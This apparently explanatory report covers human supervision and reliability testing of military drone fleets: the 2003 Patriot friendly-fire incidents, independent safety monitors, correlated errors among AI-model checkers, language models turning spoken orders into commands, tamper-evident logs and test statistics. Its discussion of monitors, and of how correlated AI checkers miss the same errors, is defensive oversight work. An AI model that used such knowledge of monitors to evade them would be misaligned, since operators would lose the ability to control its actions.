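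Boredom has a similar effect. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who became a researcher on remote supervision, warns in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* that drone supervisors can become bored and less alert when little is happening. The best remedy for long queues is to have drones settle most requests themselves, but this may leave a supervisor with little to do for long periods, who must then respond well to a sudden emergency.

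A military could measure both problems by having the software occasionally send the supervisor a clearly wrong proposal and record whether the supervisor rejects it. Twenty of these a week would take about 20 minutes of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test proposals must be unable to reach a real drone, and they must look like ordinary requests, or the supervisor will learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

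### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The best-known case of people trusting a military system too much involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Cummings and colleagues put the time to veto the computer's solution at about 15 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, but either way the crew had no time for a long investigation.

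#### What the crew could check

Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons, MIT Technology Review explains. In one case, the crew checked the computer's conclusion by sending the aircraft an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. The crew fired because they received no answer.

The signal was a weaker check than it seemed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot's computer had also already treated the missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check repeated the same evidence.

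The crew had few good ways to check the computer's classification. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

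A check on the British side had failed too. A missile unit that regularly tested the identification equipment of departing aircraft reported no fault with the Tornado, yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any signal during its mission. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft pass an identification check after take-off. A fleet should likewise require confirmation that each device has passed its check, because the absence of a fault report doesn't prove that it has.

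#### What the reviews blamed

According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The British inquiry named eight contributing factors, including the faulty equipment, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and the aircraft's route. It also faulted the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the threat from Iraq.

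The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots. In the second, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In the third, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one. The board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, that air-defence units shared too little information, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation didn't suit the conditions.

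Those conditions included about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the Patriots had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that coalition forces controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was bound to be friendly. A person who knew that might have doubted the icon, but the computer's criteria didn't include who controlled the sky.

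Cummings and colleagues attribute the shootings to automation bias. That fits the crews' training, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even a more suspicious crew would have had very little to check the icon against. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also noted that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic system and that the Patriots had stopped at least eight of the nine missiles.

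More human control solves even less of the problem in a large fleet, because the supervisor of 100 drones would open most one-minute warnings too late. The designer has to put the context into the software before the mission and give the few people supervising the fleet a source of evidence that the software hasn't already used.

### Lessons from remote drone supervision

People who supervise drones from a distance have even less contact with the outside world than the Patriot crew did. Cummings spent time in trailers with military drone operators and now sees robotaxi companies repeating the military's early mistakes. Axios describes a case in which a remote Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when the light had already turned red.

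A designer can reduce this danger by showing the age of every image. A convoy moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 12 seconds, so an order that depends on the convoy's exact position should expire if the image is 12 seconds old. The drone could also recheck the scene before acting, since its own camera has no radio delay.

Cummings also warns about confusing controls. Military operators have shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. A colleague might have noticed a hand moving towards the wrong switch, but better-arranged controls would prevent the mistake without anyone having to watch for it. She adds that the military changed its training once it understood which skills remote supervision required. One person supervising 100 drones would need to decide when to distrust the display, a skill that is hard to practise if the display is nearly always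 right.

### Independent monitors

An independent monitor can replace a second person when the danger is crossing a simple limit, such as a minimum height or a border. The main computer flies the drone while the monitor repeatedly predicts whether it is about to cross the limit. If so, the monitor takes control and performs one well-tested manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn. The monitor does so little that engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the main software.

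The US Air Force protects its pilots with a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It needs no action from the pilot, who can override it (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*).

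The system deliberately waits until the last moment. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when it needs to prevent a collision. Pilots would probably start to override a monitor that often interrupted normal flying.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop it, and a complete record would also include unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that it failed to prevent. But some of the saves are hard to dispute, such as that of a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a high-speed turn and whose F-16 was diving towards the ground when the system recovered it. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading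 the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

A monitor for the reconnaissance drones could use a formula for the lowest height at which it can safely wait:

trigger height = height error + (descent speed × delay) + descent speed² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)

If a drone is descending at 8 metres a second and the monitor takes half a second to act, the drone descends 4 metres before it starts to brake. If it can accelerate upwards at 4 metres a second squared, it needs another 8 metres to stop. Allowing for a possible error of 5 metres in its measured height brings the trigger height to 17 metres. If jamming increased the height error to 50 metres, the trigger height would rise to 62 metres, and the monitor would interrupt many safe flights. The monitor would also need a way to recognise a planned landing.

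A monitor isn't independent of the main computer if both get their height from the same satellite signals and map, because one error can make both wrong. A small downward-facing radar would give the monitor a separate height measurement, but it would add some weight and shorten battery life.

A monitor needs almost no attention from the supervisor, but it needs a lot of testing beforehand. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews in one series of F-16 tests flew for 141 hours and set off about 1,600 automatic recoveries, and that the Air Force still planned more flight tests. A monitor also can't check whether the drone is following the right convoy, because nobody can write that as a limit on height or position.

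### When two checkers make the same mistake

For judgements like that, a designer may want two programs to check each other. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of errors. If they are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But if the second checker misses half of the errors that the first one misses, it is:

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

Out of 10,000 errors, 250 would get through instead of 25. Each checker is as accurate as before, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

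Researchers usually describe this overlap as a correlation, where 0 means that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they make exactly the same ones. For two checkers that each miss a share p of errors, with correlation r:

both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5%, the second checker misses half of what the first misses when r is about 0.47.

#### Evidence from AI models

The errors of leading AI models can overlap more than this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, to pick the better of two answers to each of 400 questions. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If two fleet checkers each missed 5% of errors, and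 their misses had the same correlation, 2.9% of errors would get past both.

Buying the second model from a different company may therefore help very little. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same one. Shared training data is a likely reason, but their experiment didn't identify the cause.

Earlier work found the same pattern on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and makers differed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. All nine were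 wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

A less accurate checker can catch more errors if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues also tested smaller, openly available models, which were right about 66% of the time but whose errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. On those averages, two leading models would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and a leading model and a small one in about 3.6%. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6.5% for two leading models. If every disagreement were sent to the supervisor, the supervisor would soon be overloaded.

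People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two human checkers each missed 5% of errors, and their misses were correlated in that range, both would miss between 0.7% and 1.7% of errors. Forecasting is very different from checking drone orders, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a second person is a better check than a second similar model, though still not an independent one.

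#### Separately written programs

The same problem affects a monitor if AI writes its code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined them by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

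Human programmers have the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately failed together far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

A second checker can still be useful. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), combining several AI systems caught many more of 100 errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers, though the gains levelled off quickly. A designer should measure how many of the first checker's missed errors the second one catches, and favour a checker that uses a different sensor or method over another copy of the same approach.

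### Turning spoken orders into fleet commands

Such a check is especially important when a language model turns a supervisor's words into commands for the fleet, as the Pentagon wants the Orchestrator to do. A model told to "stop the drones" may just choose between hovering and landing, when a colleague might have asked which the supervisor meant.

One approach is to have simpler software accept or reject the plans a model proposes. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) had a small model write each plan as a behaviour tree, a kind of flowchart built from actions and conditions. A fixed program then rejected any plan with a formatting error or an action that wasn't on an approved list. After extra training, 72% of the model's plans passed, or 98% when the instructions included two examples. The test used 50 commands and simulated robots.

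Rejected plans do little harm, because the supervisor can repeat the order. A wrong plan that passes the check is more dangerous. If the supervisor asks for the north road and the model writes a valid plan for the south road, a check on format and approved actions will accept it. More fixed rules can catch some of these errors, for example by refusing any route within 500 metres of a village, but they can't determine which road the supervisor meant.

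#### How often models misunderstand speech

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured such misunderstandings in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. They synthesized speech in 11 accents. One model transcribed the speech, and a second extracted the action and the drone or team it was for. They instructed the second model to correct likely mishearings, such as "drone too" for "drone two".

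| Result over 10,000 runs | Clear audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target both right, without corrections | 51% | 42% |
| Action and target both right, with corrections | 70% | 63% |
| Critical commands wrongly executed, without corrections | 32% | 41% |
| Critical commands wrongly executed, with corrections | 7% | 15% |

The corrections helped a great deal, but even in clear audio the model got the action or the target wrong almost a third of the time. The test commands were in some ways harder to interpret than ordinary speech, because Ameri and colleagues deliberately left the target out of 15% of them and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. But nobody has shown that real soldiers under stress would be easier to understand.

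Some of the model's mistakes came from the meaning of the words rather than their sound. It confused "abort", which makes a drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover, because phrases such as "stop what you are doing" could mean either.

Ameri and colleagues have the model rate its confidence in each command. The software executes high-confidence commands but requires the operator to confirm less certain ones and all critical ones, such as aborting a mission. No operator took part in the test, so the wrongly executed commands in the table presumably include some that a person could have stopped. But a model that misinterprets an order may also give it a high rating, so the rating isn't an independent check. A second model trained on similar data would be only slightly better.

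Having the supervisor speak the action but select the drones on a map would help more, because the model would no longer have to tell "red" from "read". Selecting them this way takes a few extra seconds and a free hand.

Fixed software should generate the confirmation message from the final command, for example "LAND: all 100 drones, now". A message written by the language model might describe what the supervisor asked for instead of the command the model produced. Once the supervisor confirms, the software must send exactly that command. Running the model again could change it, because the same words can produce different swarm behaviour, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out.

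### Alarms that show the evidence

Even a good check fails if the supervisor misses or misreads the warning. An alarm should show the cause, the deadline for responding and what the drone will do if nobody responds. It should also show some of the evidence, because the Patriot's icon gave its crew a conclusion with little information to judge it by.

The supervisor of 100 drones doesn't have time to spend an extra 15 seconds looking at the evidence for every request, but could do it for the five most serious requests each hour, which would take 75 seconds in total.

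Sound can draw attention to a warning, but too much of it makes the supervisor's job harder. Ameri and colleagues cite an experiment in which sounds improved remote pilots' decisions when the pilots had little to do, but made it harder for busy pilots to keep track of where things were. If only those five serious requests made a sound, the supervisor would hear one every 12 minutes on average, and the rest could wait silently in the queue. Alarms need no extra staff during a mission, but someone has to test them with real supervisors and adjust them as the fleet changes.

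### A second person for rare commands

Some orders are serious enough to justify having a second person check them. These might include any irreversible order to more than 10 drones and any change to the limits on what the drones may do alone. If there are three such orders a day and each takes a minute to check, the checking itself takes only three minutes a day.

The main burden is keeping someone available. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once leave and sickness are included. If one duty officer at a time covered ten fleets, each fleet would need the equivalent of half a person. The supervisor of another fleet could make the checks without extra staff, but would take almost two minutes on average to answer an urgent request, including the wait and the check.

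Waiting for a second person's approval is too slow when a helicopter is about to enter the drones' airspace, so an order to leave the area should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. Other orders should expire if the second person can't be reached.

The second person also has to judge the command independently, because someone who hears the supervisor's reasoning first may simply adopt it. The second person should see the command, the map and the original images, and decide before discussing them with the supervisor. That person must also be able to refuse without harming their career, which software cannot ensure.

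### Logs and later review

Supervisors and second approvers will check more carefully if someone may review their decisions later. For each request, the log should record what the person saw, what they said, the command the software produced, who approved it, and what the drones did.

The software can make tampering visible by adding to each log entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate its code and every later one, and the result won't match a copy kept on another computer. This exposes changes but can't show that an entry was true when it was written. An enemy who captures the log could also learn how the fleet works, so the software should encrypt it.

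At 1 kilobyte each, text records of 1,200 requests a day take up only 1.2 megabytes. Keeping all the video would take more than 4 terabytes a day if every drone recorded at 4 megabits per second, so it makes sense to save only short clips around each request. If a drone crashes before sending its records, they may be lost.

Reading the logs takes far more staff time than keeping them. Reviewing 5% of the day's requests would mean 60 reviews, which would take three hours at three minutes each. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, that sample would have only a 45% chance of including any of them. Reviewers should therefore look at every serious order and near miss first, and use the random sample to check whether the supervisor has started approving everything.

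## Testing whether a fleet is reliable enough

A military has to decide whether to trust a fleet before it has many logs of how the fleet behaves, so the early evidence has to come from tests. A test that is long enough for one aircraft can be far too short for 100 machines that share their software, radio network and supervisor.

### What to measure

No single score is enough for the 100 reconnaissance drones. They might all stay in the air and still miss half the convoys, or swamp the supervisor with requests. Testers need at least seven measures, and a poor fleet could do well on any of them if the testers were careless. (As before, all figures for this fleet are illustrative.)

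| Measure | What testers record | How a poor fleet could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Device failures per device-hour | Every failure, with the conditions at the time | Most of the hours are in good weather |
| Missions completed | The share of missions that met their goal | The fleet judges its own success |
| Faults recovered without help | The share of faults, and how long each recovery took | A camera that needs restarting every 5 minutes counts as recovered |
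| Requests per device-hour | The number, and the supervisor's time on each | Drones don't report their problems |
| Time to contain a breach | The time from the first malicious action until the attack stops spreading | The clock starts only when the drone notices |
| Harmful actions | Border crossings, near-collisions and landings among people | Nobody counts near misses |
| Supervisor's errors | Wrong approvals, missed warnings, orders to the wrong drones | The operators are experts |

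Testers have to read these measures together. A designer could set the drones to send half as many requests, but that would be an improvement only if harmful actions and missed convoys didn't increase. Testers also need a record that doesn't come from the fleet. For example, they could drive 100 vehicles along the watched roads at known times and count how many the drones reported, which would expose a drone that missed vehicles because its lens was muddy.

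Average device reliability is easy to collect but can mislead. It can hide shared failures, as the earlier comparison of two 99% reliable fleets showed, and weaknesses that appear only in some conditions. Suppose a fleet's drones fail 9 times in 900 device-hours of quiet flying and 20 times in 100 device-hours under jamming. Overall they fail about once every 34 device-hours, so a planner would expect about three failures an hour among 100 drones. In an hour of jamming, about 20 would fail, leaving too few for a mission that needs 90.

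### How many flights show that a failure is rare

Suppose the military requires that a critical failure, such as a crash into a busy road, happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties. (A sortie is one flight by one drone.) If the true rate is p, the chance of flying n sorties without a critical failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a fleet with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through only 5% of the time:

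n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,995

If a fleet flies about 3,000 sorties without a critical failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its critical failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n sorties without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n at the same confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 sorties if one failure occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur.

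Testers should decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan to fly 2,995 sorties with no failures, but extend the test to 4,740 sorties if one occurs, a fleet with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A fleet that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test:

| True rate of critical failures | Passes 2,995 sorties with none allowed | Passes 4,740 sorties with one allowed |
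|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

The longer test is less likely to fail a good fleet and no more likely to pass a bad one, but it requires over 50% more sorties.

Even with only 1 critical failure per 1,000 sorties, a fleet flying the 300 sorties an hour needed to keep 100 drones in the air would have one about every 3 hours 20 minutes. To show that the fleet has no more than one a month, testers would need to fly it continuously for about three months without a critical failure.

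#### Thirty flights of 100 drones

The quickest way to get 3,000 sorties is to fly all 100 drones together 30 times, which takes as little as 10 hours in the air. These flights provide good evidence about faults that affect drones independently, such as a worn motor.

It is much weaker evidence about common-cause failures. Every drone on a flight has the same map, network, supervisor and date, so each flight tests those only once. After 30 flights without a shared failure, the rate could still be:

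1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5% of flights

Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 flights of the whole fleet, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995, or more than eight years at one flight a day.

Even faults that seem to belong to single drones may not be fully independent, since drones that fly together share the weather and perhaps a batch of batteries. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation r between the failures of drones on the same flight:

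equivalent independent sorties = total sorties ÷ (1 + (drones per flight − 1) × r)

With r at only 0.05, the 3,000 sorties are worth about 500, and the critical failure rate could be 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

Varying the flights helps more than repeating them, as the F-22's date line fault showed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing among its suggested methods. Suppose testers can switch 10 conditions on or off, such as darkness, strong wind or a failed main network. Testing every combination would take 1,024 flights, but six well-chosen flights can cover every on/off combination of any two conditions. Those six flights may reveal a fault that appears only at night with the main network down, but they can miss one that requires three conditions at once. They are also far too few to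 measure how often anything fails.

### How to get by with fewer flights

Few programmes can afford to fly a whole fleet thousands of times, so engineers use other evidence to reduce the number of flights needed. Each way of doing this depends on an assumption that testers need to check.

#### Reliability growth

Engineers fix faults as they find them, so a drone usually gets more reliable during testing. Counting its early failures at full weight would be unfair to the current version, and throwing them away would waste evidence. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the failures and estimates the present rate. One common form assumes that the total number of failures grows as a power of the testing time, for example:

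failures so far = 2 × √(device-hours)

This formula gives 20 failures in the first 100 device-hours and another 20 in the next 300, an average of 10 hours between failures over the whole 400. The slope of the curve at 400 hours gives the current rate, which is one failure every √400, or 20, hours. Engineers can therefore estimate, without a new test, that the current version runs twice as long between failures as the average.

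It also predicts how much more testing and fixing is needed. Reaching 40 hours between failures would take 1,600 device-hours, which 100 drones could fly in 16 hours each. Reaching 1,000 hours would take a million device-hours, so at some point engineers need a better design instead of more testing.

The prediction holds only if engineers keep removing causes of failure at the same pace and their fixes don't introduce new ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends plotting wrong decisions and losses of control the same way as breakdowns, but warns that most models don't account for changes in the environment. A curve based on tests in a dry desert may be useless for predicting failures on a wet coast. Because the curve is fitted to past failures, it also can't predict a shared failure that hasn't happened yet.

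#### Simulation

A computer can simulate thousands of fleet flights overnight, including in conditions too rare or dangerous to try with real drones. The guidebook suggests using software to search these simulations for boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in results. If simulated missions succeed 98% of the time in winds of 9 metres a second but only 40% of the time at 11, testers can make most of their real flights in winds between those speeds.

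This assumes that the simulator includes whatever causes the failures. A million simulated flights won't reveal a radio fault if every simulated radio is perfect. Testers can check the simulator by writing down its predictions before the real flights. If it predicts seven successes in ten flights and the fleet succeeds only twice, the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something.

#### Earlier data

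Suppose the previous version of the drone flew 2,000 sorties without a critical failure. If nothing relevant has changed, testers need only about 1,000 more to reach 3,000. A cautious tester might count each old sortie as half a new one, which leaves 2,000 to fly. Testers should set this discount by judging how similar the two versions are, and do so before they see the new results. Earlier success can be poor evidence about a change that uses the software in a new way, as CrowdStrike found.

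#### Deliberate faults

If a dangerous situation is rare, testers can create it instead of waiting for it. Suppose a drone loses contact in 1 sortie in 20. If it mishandles the loss less than 1 time in 50, lost contact causes trouble in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties:

1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

Testers can show that a drone gets into trouble at most 1 in 50 times when it loses its link by cutting the link 149 times without a failure. This takes much less testing than flying 3,000 ordinary sorties, but the overall failure rate then depends on the assumption that the link is lost on 1 in 20 sorties. If an enemy jams half of all sorties, the same drone could get into trouble on up to 1 in 100. The deliberate cuts also have to resemble real ones, and switching off a transmitter doesn't reproduce a jammed link that comes and goes.

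### A test sequence

The cheapest tests should come first, because a fault that technicians find on a bench costs far less than one that brings down 100 drones.

1. Test each component alone. Technicians run motors until they wear out, drain batteries in the cold and send the software invalid data. They also cut its network connection and use up its memory, to see whether it recovers or at least fails safely. The Pentagon's guidebook calls this failure path testing.

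2. Simulate the whole fleet. Testers look for boundaries, traffic jams over the launch area, and errors that spread from drone to drone. They can also try each rule in the authority table with every state of the radio link.

3. Put deliberate faults into real drones. Testers start with one drone over empty ground and work up to larger groups. They should include partial failures, such as a dirty lens or a motor at 60% power.

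4. Jam the drones and cut their links. Testers block each direction separately, then cut off all 100 drones at once and check that they don't all arrive at the same landing site. With the main network off, they see whether the backup can carry the whole fleet's messages.

5. Attack the software. A team plants harmless test malware, sends false position reports and tries to provoke enough false alarms to shut the fleet down. A manual that the Pentagon issued in 2026 sets procedures for cyber testing during development across all its systems, according to Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. For AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* adds attacks such as corrupting the data a model learns from.

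6. Hand the fleet to ordinary operators for full shifts. Late in a night shift and without warning, testers cause several failures at once, such as a network outage, 10 failing motors and a false intrusion alarm.

When any step reveals a fault, engineers fix it and repeat the earlier steps that the fix could affect.

Step 6 is the only one that tests the supervisor and the machines together under realistic strain, and it is also the easiest to skimp on. Both of the OFFSET commanders whom Adams and colleagues studied had helped to build their system. Testing 10 ordinary operators would be a big improvement, but even if all 10 made no serious errors during their shifts, as many as 26% of future operators could still make one. If each of the 10 worked more shifts, we would learn more about them but little about other operators.

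The step also takes a lot of work, because keeping 100 drones in the air for an eight-hour shift requires 2,400 battery changes. A military will therefore be tempted to test with 20 drones and assume that the rest would behave the same way, which is risky because a test that small would miss failures like the one in the earlier example, where the radio network filled up at 51 drones.

### What counts as a pass

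The military should set its pass marks before testing begins, or it may be tempted to choose marks that the fleet has already met. For the example fleet they could look like this, with the evidence that would support each at 95% confidence:

| Measure | Pass mark | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Device failures | Fewer than one per 24 device-hours | At most 30 failures in 1,000 device-hours |
| Missions completed | At least 95% | 59 missions with no failure, or 93 with one |
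| Faults recovered without help | At least 90% of each type | 29 deliberate faults of each type, all recovered |
| Requests | No more than 40 an hour for the whole fleet | Records from full shifts, including bad ones |
| Time to contain a breach | Under 60 seconds in at least 95% of attacks | 59 test attacks, all contained in time |
| Harmful actions | The independent monitor stops at least 99% | 299 deliberate attempts, all stopped |
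| Supervisor's errors | At least 90% of operators finish a shift without a serious one | 29 operators, all without one |

A fleet passes if it sends no more than 40 requests an hour, which keeps the supervisor's workload just below the 70% limit. The example fleet sends 50, so it would fail until its drones could resolve more problems themselves.

The threshold for harmful actions relies on the monitor because ordinary flying would take too long to show that such actions are rare enough. If the main software tries to cross a boundary in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sorties and the monitor stops 99% of those attempts, a drone crosses in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sorties. At 300 sorties an hour, that limit is about one crossing every two weeks of continuous flying. That is still too often for an international border, and the calculation assumes that the monitor and the main software fail independently.

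A good result on one measure shouldn't make up for a bad result on another, since quick repairs don't compensate for border crossings. But requiring a fleet to pass the tests on all seven measures can reject good fleets. If a good fleet has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it passes all seven only 48% of the time. Longer tests that allow a failure or two would reduce this problem.

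The 59 attacks are also limited as evidence because they cover only attacks like the ones the testers tried, and an enemy will look for one they didn't try.

### Retesting after software changes

A passing result applies only to the software version that testers flew. If the fleet gets new software every two weeks and the full test sequence takes two months, each version will be replaced before it finishes testing, so the military has to decide which changes matter most.

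| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New layout for the supervisor's screen | Test shifts with operators, including alarms |
| New map or list of landing sites | Automatic checks, simulation and a small first group of drones |
| Retrained camera software | Tests on images its developers have never seen, then real flights |
| A drone may do more without approval | That action in every state of the link, then a simulation of the whole fleet |
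| New flight-control, radio or cyber-defence software | The whole sequence |
| Change to the independent monitor | All the boundary tests, then the whole sequence |

The size of a software change is a poor guide to its risk. A one-line change to a distance limit can affect every drone, while a large rewrite of the code for maintenance reports may affect none in flight. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends code isolation, which means keeping critical software separate from the rest. Engineers can then change the maintenance code and still rely on earlier tests of the flight controls.

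Retrained AI needs especially careful testing. According to the Department of Defense's manual, training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A retrained model may do better on average but worse on one kind of truck, so testers should compare it with the previous version case by case.

### Continuing the evidence in service

Regular use can eventually provide the evidence about shared failures that testing couldn't. If a fleet flies one mission a day for a year without a shared failure, the rate is probably below 0.8% of missions. Ten fleets with the same record could lower that limit to 0.08%, provided they all run the same software. But fleets flying on the same day share a satellite network, so their 10 missions test that network only once.

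The manual requires each programme, before fielding a system, to set criteria that will trigger further testing. It lists new sensors, new sources of data and a changing threat as reasons to measure performance again. Test organisations must also support automatic alerts, a way to return to an earlier version, and prompt detection of data drift, which happens when conditions no longer resemble the data a model learned from. In the example fleet, the first snow could cause data drift if the camera software had learned only from summer roads.

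The threshold for an alert should allow for chance variation. If 100 drones flying around the clock normally have 100 failures a day, and the failures are independent, most days will have between 80 and 120. A day with 130 is worth investigating, and even a single border crossing needs immediate investigation, whether or not the day's failure count is normal.

One weakness of service records compared with test records is that nobody can inspect a drone that doesn't return from enemy territory to find out whether the enemy shot it down or its software failed. A unit that blames every loss on the enemy will overestimate how reliable its drones are.

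### The Pentagon's guidance

Developmental testing helps engineers improve a weapon's design. Operational testing comes later and puts the weapon in the hands of typical users in realistic conditions. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, operational testing is meant to show whether the weapon would be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications.

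The Pentagon's manual on operational testing, in force since December 2024, covers much of the testing a fleet needs. Testers must withhold some data from developers, and that data must include unfamiliar conditions. They must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice and respond when it does something unexpected. Simulations must cover rare and dangerous conditions. But the manual's procedures don't specify a failure rate or number of tests, so each programme has to choose its own.

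It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until procedures for testing them mature. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that turns a supervisor's spoken orders into fleet commands, which is one of the parts most in need of testing. The Department of Defense's more general manual, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), presumably still applies.

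The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and a later one on autonomous systems. The guidebook on autonomous systems, which is advisory, describes the department's measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together as not yet comprehensive or mature, a serious gap for a fleet with one supervisor.

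### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new American weapons work before troops get them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink immediately. He wrote in a Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems.

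The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The cut in authorised civilian posts was steeper, from 126 to 30. Civilian posts had risen back to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year.

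The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Stopping work on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that a drone fleet has to survive.

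The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a faster route to the field, and its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid legally required testing. GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a case where that had happened.

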